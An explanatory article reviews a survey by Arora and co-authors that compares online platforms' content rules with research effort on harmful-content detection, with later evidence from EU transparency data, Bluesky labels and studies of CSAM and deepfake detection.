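# "Detecting Harmful Content on Online Platforms: What Platforms Need vs. Where Research Efforts Go", by Arora, Nakov, Augenstein and co-authors

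## The survey, its authors and its question

"Detecting Harmful Content on Online Platforms: What Platforms Need vs. Where Research Efforts Go" is a survey article published in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2023. Its eleven authors, with Arnav Arora first and Isabelle Augenstein last, compared the published rules of 42 online platforms with computing research on detecting harmful posts. They concluded that the two are poorly matched, with researchers paying little attention to some kinds of content that many platforms prohibit. They present the article as the first survey in computing to relate detection methods to platforms' policies.

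### Content moderation and detectors

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules or the law, then removing, hiding or labelling them. Such posts include hate speech, bullying, misinformation, spam, graphic violence and the promotion of self-harm. In an interview with Grady (2023), *5 Q's for Guillaume Bouchard, CEO and Co-Founder at Checkstep*, Bouchard, one of the survey's authors, described how moderation usually develops. A young platform treats it as customer service and has people check every post. When there are too many posts to check by hand, the platform starts filtering by keyword, which is quick to set up but causes problems of its own. Eventually it wants a system that learns from data and can change as its needs change.

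Such a system contains detectors, programs that decide whether a post belongs to a category of harmful content. To build a detector, people first sort posts into categories to produce a labelled dataset. A model then learns from part of this dataset which posts go with which label. The developers test the model on labelled posts left out of its training, because a model can do well on familiar posts by memorising them.

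A project in which Augenstein took part is a full-scale example of these steps. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) built detectors for anti-immigrant hostility in comments on the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. They collected 467,660 comments, discarded duplicates, empty comments and comments in other languages, and used a language model to pick out the 25,974 that concerned immigration. Six paid annotators labelled 5,000 of these. The team trained detectors on 3,800 and reserved the other 1,200, each labelled by at least three people, for tuning and testing.

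Labelling the comments proved difficult. When a pilot group decided in one step whether a comment was anti-immigrant, their agreement was only 0.175, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team therefore split the decision into two yes-or-no questions: whether the comment refers to immigrants, refugees or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively, for instance through stereotypes or by blaming them for social problems. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a related measure, which is still moderate. A detector trained on such labels reproduces one definition of hostility as a particular group of people applied it. If a platform defines hostility differently, the detector will make mistakes by the platform's standard, even if it scored well in testing.

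Since the survey appeared, language models have taken over some of this work. Hakimi and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 label the whole immigration pool for $28, whereas the 3,800 human training labels had cost $316. Detectors trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better, although the test still relied on human judgement. Developers can instead skip the training and give a model the written policy. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describe gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reads a developer's policy and returns a label for a post, with an explanation. They caution that a policy given as a prompt does not fully control what the model does.

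### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 posts break a rule. A detector flags 20 posts, and 15 of those really are violations. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly violations, here 15/20 = 0.75. Recall is the share of violations that the detector flags, here 15/30 = 0.5. Researchers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6

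The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a detector needs both good precision and good recall to get a good F1. A detector that flagged all 1,000 posts would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.03, which give an ordinary average of 0.515 but an F1 of about 0.06. Plain accuracy would be even more misleading. The detector in the example classifies 980 of the 1,000 posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would get 970 right.

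Some papers, including one by Hakimi and colleagues, report macro-F1, which averages the F1 for violations with the F1 for harmless posts. Harmless posts are plentiful and easy to classify, so in the example their F1 is 0.99 and the detector's macro-F1 is 0.79, compared with an F1 of 0.6 for violations alone.

Low precision means the platform takes down posts it should have left alone, and low recall means violations stay up. Recall is harder to measure on a live platform because someone has to search the posts that nobody flagged. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), annotators looked at posts on the social network Bluesky that resembled content the platform had already moderated. They judged that nearly 35% were unsafe and had been missed. Because these posts were more likely than most to break a rule, the figure does not give Bluesky's recall, but it does show that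 many violations can go unnoticed.

### Earlier readings of platform rules

The authors argue that there is a "dichotomy" between the content platforms try to curb and the content researchers try to detect. To test this, they needed a list of what platforms prohibit and another of what researchers study. They could build on work from outside the detection literature for the first list.

In *Custodians of the Internet*, a book about how social media companies moderate, Gillespie (2018) examined the content guidelines of more than sixty social networks, image and video archives, app stores and blogging platforms. Most platforms state their rules in two documents. The terms of service are a contract, which lawyers write with future litigation in mind, and the community guidelines explain in plain language what users may and may not post. The survey accepts either document as a platform's policy.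 Gillespie found the guidelines of the large general-purpose platforms strikingly similar, since these companies face the same problems and look to one another for answers. The details varied more. For instance, most platforms took one of four positions on sexual content: a few banned even suggestive behaviour, many banned nudity, others banned only explicit material, and Blogger, Tumblr and Flickr allowed pornography at the time.

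Two years later, Jiang, Middler and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Community Guidelines on Social Media Platforms*, sorted the guidelines of 11 major platforms into 66 types of rule. They reported that the rules varied greatly between platforms, and reasoned that platforms with limited capacity to moderate must choose which misbehaviour to concentrate on. This seems to contradict Gillespie, but the difference may be in the level of detail, since platforms can share a broad heading such as harassment and still have different specific rules under it.

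The survey follows these works in treating published rules as evidence of what platforms want to keep out, and in sorting the rules of many platforms into common types. It adds a list of the topics that research covers. For each topic, its authors counted the platforms that prohibit it and the research papers that mention it. They also tracked spam, which Gillespie had set aside.

Gillespie pointed out that a platform's written rules may not closely match the rules it enforces. Platforms also use guidelines to reassure advertisers that the site is safe for their brands and to persuade lawmakers that no further regulation is necessary. The phrase "what platforms need" in the survey's title therefore goes somewhat beyond what policies can show. Policies are good evidence of what a company has declared unacceptable, but weaker evidence of how its moderators spend their time or which detectors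 they lack.

### From the 2021 preprint to the 2023 survey

The first version of the paper came out in 2021 under another title, "Detecting Abusive Language on Online Platforms: A Critical Analysis". Its authors compared the policies of ten platforms or companies with the research on abusive language, in prose and without counts.

Arora and co-authors considered the most important mismatch to be legal. Platforms have to moderate unlawful content, whereas researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, had built detectors that assess only a text's meaning. Detecting unlawful posts would also require knowledge of the relevant country's law, which the models of the time did not explicitly contain. Gillespie collected examples of how these laws differ. Germany and France prohibit the promotion of Nazism, while the United States gives speech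 much wider protection. Turkey makes it a crime to defame Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the country's founder, and Facebook complied by removing such posts when users flagged them. A detector that uses only the text will give the same answer for a sentence in a country where it is legal as in one where it is a crime.

The preprint added that meaning also depends on things outside the text. Someone who tags a friend in a photograph of farm animals may be recalling a pleasant day out or mocking the friend's religion. People targeted by a slur sometimes adopt it for themselves, so a moderator needs to know who is speaking before deciding whether the word is hateful.

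For the 2023 version, the authors widened the subject from abusive language to harmful content in general, raised the number of platforms to 42, and calculated the number of papers on each topic per platform that prohibits it. This made the argument more quantitative. The legal mismatch is a difference in kind that readers judge by thinking about what detectors do, whereas other researchers can check a shortage of papers on a topic by counting again. The claim of a shortage is also more prone to error, because it depends on which platforms and papers are counted and how each topic is defined.

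Both versions share one entry on the preprint server arXiv, and some links to it open the older version from 2021, which readers can recognise by its title and its ten platforms. Some statements about the paper's findings are true of only one version.

### Checkstep and the authors' interests

Most of the authors were affiliated with Checkstep, a London company that sells AI moderation software to online platforms. Bouchard is its co-founder and chief executive. Checkstep lists two other co-authors as advisers, Kyle Dent for AI ethics and Ameya Bhatawdekar for product. The company has described Augenstein as its co-head of research, while her *Curriculum Vitae* lists her as deputy head of research and founding employee. She held the post part-time from September 2020 to February 2022, alongside an associate professorship at the University of Copenhagen, so she worked for Checkstep when the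 preprint came out but had left by the time the journal published the survey. Arora was a doctoral student on one of her research projects in Copenhagen.

These connections gave the authors knowledge that few academics have. Bouchard had managed an AI integrity team at Facebook in London, and Bhatawdekar had developed systems at Microsoft and Facebook to protect people from abuse. People in such jobs learn which violations cause problems for a platform and where published methods fail.

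The same connections created a commercial interest in the conclusion. If public research does not meet platforms' needs, platforms have more reason to buy from a company that says it can. Bouchard told Grady that Checkstep began as a side project during the first Covid-19 lockdown and "became a real thing" when its founders realised governments were planning to regulate online harms. He said the product's strengths included explaining moderation decisions and adapting quickly to new threats. The 2021 preprint forecast that research would move towards explainable and adaptable detectors, which is close to what the company was selling.

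None of this makes the survey's figures wrong, and anyone can check them by rereading the policies or repeating the paper counts. The interest matters more for choices that depend on judgment, such as which platforms to include and whether to describe a prohibition as a "need".

### Augenstein's own views

Augenstein, one of the paper's eleven authors, gave her own views in an interview that Checkstep published in 2021, while she was working there. She called online harms a substantial societal problem and said that, without a change in culture, the realistic remedy was to moderate harmful content semi-automatically. She described a system in which software finds suspect posts and supplies information, and human moderators check the result.

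Drawing on psychology, she argued that because people's core beliefs are very difficult to change, moderators should catch disinformation before it spreads, with the help of automatic fact checks. She said that explanations of a model's output help developers find out why the model makes mistakes. They also let moderators verify predictions more easily, especially in fact-checking, where the answer depends on outside knowledge.

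Asked in an interview about the criticism that moderation suppresses free speech, Augenstein replied that the idea of free speech is far older than social media. She said that spreading and weaponising information used to be much harder, but now anyone online can do it anonymously and with few repercussions. She concluded that we must weigh free speech carefully against the harm it can cause. Her main example was the effect of image-sharing platforms on depression and suicide among teenagers. She thought moderation could only partly address this, for instance by finding posts that glorify anorexia, and she wanted a careful audit of the platforms themselves. She did not say in the interview who should balance speech against harm, or how a detector should treat posts on which reasonable people disagree.

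Among the academics who could help, she named psychologists, who study how people perceive misinformation, computer scientists, who develop detection methods, and lawyers, who know how legislation applies in different countries. She said they could advise platforms, moderation companies and, "perhaps most crucially", the governments that write new laws. The survey qualifies its own comparison of platforms' needs with research by stating that academic research "should not aim to follow industrial needs". On this view, if many platforms prohibit a topic and few researchers study it, moderators can expect little help from published work. Whether researchers should take up the topic depends on how much harm the content does and whether a university is the right place to work on it.

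## Reading platform policies to find what platforms prohibit

### Choosing and reading the policies

Arora and colleagues picked 42 platforms that differ in subject, audience and need for moderation. The largest groups are eight general forums, such as Reddit and Discord, and eight finance forums, such as StockTwits and Motley Fool. There are also six health forums and five social media platforms: Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, TikTok and Girl Tribe, a small network for women. The other fifteen are five specialised sites such as Airbnb and Shutterstock, four marketplaces, two gaming forums, the dating app Bumble, and three companies that each offer several kinds of service (Google, Apple and Spotify).

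The paper covers only platforms that publish their rules. It leaves out Parler, Gab, Bitchute and Koo because people often use such sites to escape moderation elsewhere and because other researchers had already studied them.

"Detecting Harmful Content on Online Platforms" begins with the policies of Facebook, Twitter, Google, Apple and Amazon. For each of 19 topics, it records whether the company mentions the topic explicitly, implies it, covers it under a broader heading, mentions it only in the rules of a single service, or leaves it out. Facebook covers nearly all of the topics. Google's general terms are basic, with the details in separate policies for services such as Maps and Meet. Apple and Amazon rely on broad bans on illegal or threatening material, and neither mentions self-harm.

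Arora and co-authors searched the policies of all 42 platforms for keywords. They compiled a list of words for each of 15 topics, partly by hand, from language that policies commonly use. The list for hate speech includes "racist", "ageist" and "homophobic". Because platforms spread their rules over several documents, they downloaded each platform's main policy and every page it links to. They converted the text to lower case, removed numbers, punctuation and web addresses, and counted the matches. This gave them each topic's coverage, the number of platforms that mention it.

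| Topic | Coverage (of 42 platforms) |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41 |
| Graphic content | 41 |
| Violence | 40 |
| Illegal content | 40 |
| Spam | 39 |
| Bullying and harassment | 37 |
| Misinformation | 35 |
| Dangerous organisations | 29 |
| Child sexual abuse | 26 |
| Sexual abuse | 24 |
| Self-harm | 22 |
| Impersonation | 19 |
| Human trafficking | 15 |
| Political propaganda | 11 |
| Sexual solicitation | 5 |

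Gatsby, a finance platform, is the only platform without a rule on hate speech or graphic content, and its policy covers none of the 15 topics. Finance forums have the lowest coverage of any group, and social media has the highest. Gaming forums cover more topics on average than general forums, which Arora et al. attribute to pressure from the press and regulators. Bumble and half the health forums have no explicit rule on self-harm, although Arora et al. think the topic should matter to them.

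### Errors in the counts

The authors read five companies' policies by hand and also searched them for keywords, and the results sometimes conflict. They found no mention of graphic content when reading Apple's policy, but the keyword search found a rule on it for every platform except Gatsby. They found nothing about sexual solicitation in Twitter's policy, but the search found all 15 topics there. The hand-made table lists sexual solicitation as mentioned in Google's Maps policy, whereas the keyword search found it only for social media and gaming forums. The hand-reading results are also inconsistent with each other, because the table marks child sexual abuse as absent from Amazon's policy, while the text includes it under Amazon's ban on illegal acts.

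Some of these conflicts may arise because the two procedures covered different pages. Others probably come from matching words without considering their context. For example, "graphics" is common in copyright clauses, and a page can mention violence without forbidding it.

Arora et al. acknowledge that their keyword lists differ in length, which could affect the number of matches. If each keyword had a 10% chance of appearing in a platform's pages for some unrelated reason, independently of the others, a list of 5 keywords would produce a false match on 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% of platforms, and a list of 20 on 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. Longer policies are also more likely to produce false matches. Arora et al. attribute the high coverage of social media to public scrutiny, but part of it may reflect how many pages these companies publish.

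Small differences in the table, such as 41 versus 39, therefore mean little. The contrast between hate speech and sexual solicitation is too large to be an artefact of this kind, though the exact figure of five is uncertain. If the hand reading is right, the list should include Google instead of Twitter, which leaves the total unchanged.

Each platform also counts once, so Facebook has the same weight as a small investment forum. This makes sense for estimating how many companies might want a detector, but it doesn't show how many people or posts a rule affects. The results also depend on the mix of platforms. With fewer finance forums in the sample, most topics would have had a higher percentage.

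### Whether a rule shows a need

Bumble's policies do not mention self-harm, which shows that a platform can have a problem without a rule about it. Platforms can also deal with a problem without detecting harmful content. According to the survey, for example, the classified advertising site Craigslist responded to sexual solicitation by closing its whole personals section.

When a rule does exist, it may be too vague to build a detector from. Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet*, studied all 43 platforms that host users' content on a June 2022 list of the top 200 websites. They covered only copyright infringement, harmful speech and misleading content. Like Arora and colleagues, they used software and keywords to find the relevant pages, but people then annotated more than 1,000 pages, following a scheme the team had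 developed with legal experts.

All three topics were common across the 43 platforms, which fits the survey's high figures for hate speech and misinformation. But Schaffner and colleagues found that platforms rarely define what they intend to moderate, so two platforms may both count as covering hate speech without either saying which posts it would remove. Their study also covers copyright, which the survey does not track even though it is among the subjects on which platforms have the clearest legal duties.

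Policies also change, and Arora and colleagues worked from copies they had saved at one point in time. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced the end of its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. It also rewrote its hate speech policy to allow some statements about immigrants and about gay and transgender people that it had previously prohibited. A keyword search would probably have found Facebook rules on hate speech and misinformation both before and after, because the same terms still appeared even though the rules had changed. A detector trained on the old rules would have started to make mistakes as soon as the new ones took effect.

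### The EU's record of moderation decisions

Enforcement records show more directly what platforms do. The Digital Services Act, a European Union law adopted in 2022, requires a platform that removes or restricts a user's content to send that user a "statement of reasons". The platform must also file a copy, without personal data, in the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*, which opened in September 2023. The duty at first applied only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, then extended to others in February 2024. In August 2026 the database's front page showed 3.7 billion statements from 365 platforms over the previous six months.

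Each statement gives either the law or the platform's own terms as the ground for the decision. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) analysed 131 million statements filed between 19 and 28 November 2023 and found that 99.8% cited terms and 0.2% cited illegality. Researchers often repeat the first figure as "over 99.8%".

More than half of those statements came from Google Shopping, where the most common complaint was promotional text laid over a product image. But later data suggest that the figure was not peculiar to online shopping. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025. On Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and TikTok, more than 99% of statements concerned breaches of the platform's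 terms that it had acted on unprompted. X was the exception, because it files statements only about illegal content.

This may undercut the 2021 preprint's emphasis on unlawful content less than it seems to, because a decision based on a platform's terms may still concern unlawful content. LinkedIn and Pinterest told the Commission that they file content under their terms when it breaks both the terms and the law. Snapchat, the only platform to use the database's field for such cases systematically, marked 28.9% of its terms-based actions as also involving illegal content. In the 2023 sample, Kaushal and colleagues found Amazon citing German packaging law when it reported a breach of its terms.

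The 99.8% figure therefore reflects how platforms justify their decisions and doesn't measure how much of the content was unlawful. It still weakens one part of the preprint's argument, because if platforms enforce the same terms everywhere, a detector can serve most of their decisions without any knowledge of national law. *Trading nuance for scale*, another study of the database, found that platforms had applied 99% of decisions uniformly across the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. The remaining cases may still be the most serious, since an advertising breach and a terrorist video each count as one decision.

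### Enforcement by topic

The database is less helpful for finding out which topics platforms enforce. Every statement must include one of 17 categories as well as the ground, but three of the categories are catch-alls. One of these, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", topped the Commission's ranking in August 2026. Unsafe or prohibited products and breaches of consumer information rules came next, which suggests that shopping sites account for much of the total.

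Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) measured how much eight social media platforms relied on the generic category in *When Transparency Falls Short*. The category's average share was 42.7% in the database's first 100 days and 41.0% between late July and October 2024. The 99.8% figure concerns the ground for a decision, not its category, but Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (October 2026) confuse the two in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*.

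Their main contribution is to examine whether the categories fit the rules that platforms write. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to match each passage in 447 policy documents from 31 large services to the 17 categories. The model assigned the generic category most often, in 21.4% of cases. However, on a test sample of 75 passages, its precision was only 0.298 when measured against a single annotator's labels, so the annotator disagreed with most of its matches. This is a reason for caution about any automated reading of policies, including a keyword count.

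Ranucci and colleagues have firmer evidence in the Commission's own definitions. The generic category includes nudity, adult sexual material and goods that a platform does not allow. The form itself causes some of the vagueness, because any breach of a more specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so a platform can often choose between two correct answers.

The platforms' own wording, where they provide it, is more informative. In the sample from November 2023, Pinterest gave adult content as the reason for 87.4% of the decisions based on its terms, hateful activities for 4.8% and self-injury for 1.9%. TikTok named harassment and bullying in 32.9% and hate speech in 8%, but another 26.1% referred only to its "Community Guidelines". Facebook cited the same section of its terms every time.

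Other faults make the database risky to use for comparisons. Platforms report on themselves, and most leave the optional fields empty. Tessa and colleagues found more than 12,000 TikTok statements that dated the moderation before the publication. X reports that people moderate nearly all of its content without any software on the day it appears, which is implausible. Since July 2025 platforms have had to use a common format for their separate transparency reports. These reports should match the database, but Trujillo and colleagues found that they often do not. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported nearly 30 million actions that it took against users' content on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contains only 170,000 such actions.

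### Bluesky's public labels

Bluesky has about 40 million users and publishes every label that its moderation service applies, so outsiders can look at the posts themselves, which the EU database does not contain. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected all the labels from 2025 in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. They found 15.7 million labels on posts and could retrieve the posts for 10.7 million of them. Most of the other posts had disappeared or were on servers that did not respond.

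They used the time between a post and its label to judge whether software or a person had applied the label, and their conclusions largely agree with Bluesky's transparency reports. To estimate precision, they sampled about 111 posts for each of nine labels and judged whether each post was unsafe.

| Label | Number on posts | Median delay | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 7,360,828 | 5.5 seconds | 1.000 |
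| Sexual | 2,243,593 | 6.2 seconds | 0.856 |
| Nudity | 271,246 | 8.1 seconds | 0.937 |
| Rude | 219,712 | 8.4 days | 0.509 |
| Sexual-figurative (art) | 134,942 | 10.8 days | 0.955 |
| Graphic media | 93,788 | 4.9 seconds | 0.802 |
| Spam | 78,077 | 1.7 seconds | not tested |
| Intolerant | 38,021 | 13.0 days | 0.667 |
| Threat | 11,640 | 10.8 days | 0.892 |
| Self-harm | 10,187 | 10.2 seconds | 0.919 |

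The remaining 220,000 or so labels record actions, mostly takedowns. "Porn" and "sexual" together account for 90% of the total, and there are about 190 "porn" labels for every "intolerant" one. The survey's hand-made table has a row for nudity and pornography, but they are not among the 15 topics in its keyword count. The survey therefore gives no coverage figure for the content that Bluesky labels most often and that Pinterest acted on most often in the 2023 sample.

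The label counts are not a ranking of needs, however. Most labels do not remove anything. By default a "porn" label hides a post and a "sexual" label puts a warning on it, but users can change these settings. The counts also depend on what Bluesky can automate. Its software checks images within seconds, while human moderators mostly see the posts that someone has reported.

Singh and colleagues also examined 1,000 random posts to estimate recall. They judged 27 to be unsafe, of which Bluesky had labelled six, a recall of 0.222. Ten of the 27 were of kinds that Bluesky labels with software, including all six it had labelled. The other 17 were of kinds it leaves to people, such as rudeness and intolerance. These kinds make up only a small part of the labels but most of the unsafe posts in the random sample.

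The recall estimate is rough because it rests on just 27 unsafe posts, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.41. The researchers judged the posts themselves and saw replies without the surrounding conversation, which may explain some of the disagreement over "rude" and "intolerant". Posts that Bluesky took down before the researchers could collect them are missing, so the counts probably understate the most serious violations. Bluesky is also not typical of the 42 platforms. It has large communities that post erotic art and other adult material, while a finance forum or a marketplace would have a very different mix of content.

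## Counting research papers and calculating the gap

### The arXiv search

Arora and colleagues estimated the amount of research on each topic by searching arXiv, where many computer scientists post their papers before or alongside formal publication. They searched computer science papers from 2015 to 2021 for policy-related keywords and counted the results. A paper therefore counts if it mentions a topic, even if its authors didn't try to detect anything.

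The authors then calculated a papers-per-platform ratio for each topic by dividing its number of papers by its coverage (how many of the 42 platforms mention it).

| Topic | arXiv papers | Platforms | Papers per platform | Share of paper matches | Share of platform mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual solicitation | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| Child sexual abuse | 12 | 26 | 0.46 | 0.2% | 6.1% |
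| Sexual abuse | 24 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Graphic content | 79 | 41 | 1.93 | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Human trafficking | 53 | 15 | 3.53 | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Self-harm | 102 | 22 | 4.64 | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Dangerous organisations | 142 | 29 | 4.90 | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Violence | 255 | 40 | 6.38 | 5.1% | 9.4% |
| Bullying and harassment | 276 | 37 | 7.46 | 5.5% | 8.7% |
| Impersonation | 192 | 19 | 10.11 | 3.8% | 4.5% |
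| Spam | 434 | 39 | 11.13 | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Political propaganda | 209 | 11 | 19.00 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Hate speech | 1,089 | 41 | 26.56 | 21.7% | 9.7% |
| Illegal content | 1,113 | 40 | 27.82 | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| Misinformation | 1,029 | 35 | 29.40 | 20.5% | 8.3% |

Dividing the number of papers on a topic by the number of platforms that cover it gives 1,029/35 = 29.4 for misinformation, 79/41 = 1.93 for graphic content, and 1/5 = 0.2 for sexual solicitation. Misinformation has about 15 times as many papers per platform as graphic content. Arora et al. base their claim of a mismatch on the wide spread of these ratios, and single out graphic content and violence as topics that many platforms cover but few researchers study.

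The last two columns, which are not in the survey, show each figure as a percentage of its column total. The totals are 5,010 paper matches and 424 platform mentions, with each platform counted once per topic. Hate speech, illegal content and misinformation account for 64% of the matches but 27% of the mentions. Graphic content accounts for 1.6% of the matches and 9.7% of the mentions.

If papers were spread in proportion to mentions, every topic would have 5,010/424 ≈ 11.8 papers per platform. Only four topics exceed that average, though spam comes close. The three largest topics raise the average considerably. Among the other twelve, it is 1,779/308 ≈ 5.8, and violence is slightly above it at 6.38. The case that researchers neglect violence therefore depends on comparing it with three unusually popular topics. Graphic content is well below both averages.

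These shares are based on matches rather than distinct papers, so a paper about violent threats against a religious minority could count under violence, hate speech and harassment. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of research on language models and harmful content, also counts a paper under every type of harm it addresses, so its totals exceed the number of studies.

### Weaknesses of the ratio

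Coverage can't exceed 42 and ranges from 5 to 41, while the paper counts range from 1 to 1,113, so the ratio depends mostly on the paper count. Ranking the topics by paper count alone gives nearly the same order (the rank correlation is 0.95), and no topic moves by more than three places. The policies that Arora and colleagues collected and searched therefore have little influence on the final ranking.

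Political propaganda moves furthest up the table. It has fewer papers than violence or bullying, but only 11 platforms mention it, so its ratio is two and a half to three times as high as theirs. If 39 platforms mentioned it, as many as mention spam, its ratio would fall from 19 to 5.4. Arora et al. conclude that political propaganda and misinformation both have high ratios, but the ratios are high for different reasons. At the other end of the table, sexual solicitation has only one paper, so a second would have doubled its ratio.

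Dividing by the number of platforms also implies that a topic needs more papers when more platforms prohibit it. This seems doubtful, because forty platforms can use the same published method as easily as four. The amount of research a topic needs probably depends more on its difficulty. For example, a misinformation detector has to keep up with new claims and needs knowledge from outside the post, which could justify many more papers than a simpler problem would.

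The search words are another source of error. "Illegal" is very broad, since computer scientists also use it for invalid instructions, forbidden moves in a game and unlicensed copying. If it was among the keywords for illegal content, many of the 1,113 papers may have nothing to do with moderation. The trend over time fits this suspicion, because the count for illegal content was consistently high, while papers on hate speech and misinformation increased steeply after 2017 as those subjects became prominent. Papers on graphic content may be undercounted, because a paper on recognising fights or injuries in video might not contain that phrase.

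The keyword search did not cover some topics, including revenge porn, animal abuse, medical advice, nudity and pornography, so they have no ratio. Leaving out pornography matters most, because pornography dominates Bluesky's labels. Researchers have worked on detecting nudity since at least 2010, and Yahoo released a general-purpose pornography detector that others have built on. Platforms' needs and published research could match fairly well on this topic.

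The search also missed work outside arXiv. Some researchers publish only in journals or conference proceedings, and companies may keep their detectors private, partly to avoid helping people evade them. A low count may therefore mean that little research exists or that the search missed it.

### Child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse has the second-lowest ratio, with 12 papers for 26 platforms. Arora and colleagues attribute the small number of papers on this and other sensitive topics to the difficulty of obtaining data. If the cause were neglect, researchers could fix it by taking up these topics, but they cannot lift legal restrictions on data themselves.

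*Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) explains that only trained law enforcement officers may access the images, and describes this barrier as necessary. Someone allowed to test a model on the images may still not be allowed to train one on them, because people can sometimes recover training data from a finished model. The British government forbids even the police to train models on its national database of such images.

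Researchers have adapted by training models on related tasks for which they can lawfully obtain images, such as estimating a person's age or recognising types of room. Police partners then test the models on real material. This practice probably lowers the arXiv count, since a paper on age estimation may not contain the keywords for child sexual abuse. In a short review, Coelho et al. cite roughly a dozen related studies from 2015 to 2021, as many as the whole arXiv search found, and several of the cited studies deal only with age or nudity.

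The law has begun to change, but only for the related problem of testing whether AI systems can produce abuse material. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares the law of England and Wales with that of the United States. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to authorise organisations to carry out such tests. The legal defence this provides was not yet in operation when the paper was written, and the United States has no equivalent. The paper lists legal barriers and the effect of the work on researchers' welfare among the reasons the area remains underexplored.

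Platforms can detect known abusive images without relying on public research. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of images that investigators have already confirmed as abusive. The best-known example is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft Research and the computer scientist Hany Farid began developing in 2009. It can match images despite changes such as resizing. A platform can use it without holding the original images or training a detector, so it can still find known images even when few papers are published on the subject.

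However, hash matching cannot recognise new material, and generative AI has made this limitation more serious. According to the Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection*, an explainer from an industry body, matching is still a core part of detection, and companies increasingly combine it with classifiers that can find unknown images.

Research on such classifiers continues under the same restrictions. In *Classifying by Proxy*, Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues (2026) combined several existing models. Only a small final component was trained on abuse images, and access to it is restricted. On a dataset held by Brazil's Federal Police, the system reached a balanced accuracy of 91.9%, which is the average of the share of abusive images and the share of other images it classified correctly.

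This result is useful to investigators sorting the contents of a seized computer, but a platform has a harder problem. If one in 10,000 uploaded images were abusive and the classifier correctly labelled 91.9% of both abusive and harmless images, it would flag about 880 harmless images for every abusive one it found. A platform would need far fewer false alarms or a great many reviewers.

The low ratio for child sexual abuse therefore mostly reflects obstacles to research, and is little guide to how well platforms deal with known images. Graphic content is more likely to be neglected, because no comparable restriction prevents researchers from collecting most violent images. The distress these images cause annotators may still deter researchers, though, and Bluesky's software already labels graphic media within seconds with reasonable precision.

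### Newer counts

The survey's search ended in 2021. Saha and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)*, cover a longer period at one venue, the International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media. They searched the titles and abstracts of 2,139 contributions from 2007 to 2026 for words that signal concern about harm or information integrity. The share containing at least one such word rose from 6.2% in 2007–2011 to 27.0% in 2017–2021 and 38.1% in 2022–2026.

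Part of the increase is an artefact, because longer abstracts are more likely to match a search. The median abstract grew from 113 words in 2007 to 190 in 2026. Saha and Chandrasekharan found a smaller rise when they used only the first 100 words of each abstract, from 5.7% in the first period to 31.0% in the last. They also point out that a matching word doesn't make harm the main subject of a paper, which is equally true of the arXiv count. Interest in online harm has clearly kept growing, but their figures don't separate hate speech from self-harm or spam, so they can't show whether the neglected topics have caught up.

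In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) classified 438 deepfake detection papers from 2017 to 2025 by topic. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 (71%) concerned manipulated video of public figures and 111 concerned cloned voices or other synthetic audio. Only one was mainly about sexual images that people make of classmates, colleagues or other acquaintances without consent. Another dealt with fakes that spread through private messages, and none dealt with detecting a cloned voice during a live call.

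Raza assigned each paper to one main category, so these shares, unlike those for the arXiv search, add up to the total. Raza also compared them with evidence of harm instead of platform policies. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In 2024, a wave of sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 South Korean schools, and over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. But Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding a national election that year.

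One paper is almost certainly too low a count for research as a whole. Raza acknowledges that the search found little at conferences on security and human-computer interaction, where authors tend to write about deepfakes as a form of misuse. Mai and colleagues cite several studies of the websites and model-sharing platforms behind non-consensual images. But those studies mostly describe the trade without offering a detector, so the shortage of detection methods looks real.

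Raza's explanation for the imbalance may also apply to the survey's topics. Researchers prefer problems with an established benchmark, a public dataset on which everyone tests, because reviewers can then compare a new method with older ones. Ten of the 13 widely used deepfake benchmarks consist of public figures' faces or talking-head videos, and none contains intimate images made by acquaintances. Data for the more harmful categories is scarce and legally restricted. The press also gives more coverage to dramatic political fakes than to the many private cases. By this explanation, the number of papers on a topic depends heavily on what data was available when the field began.

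### Datasets for hate speech and offensive language

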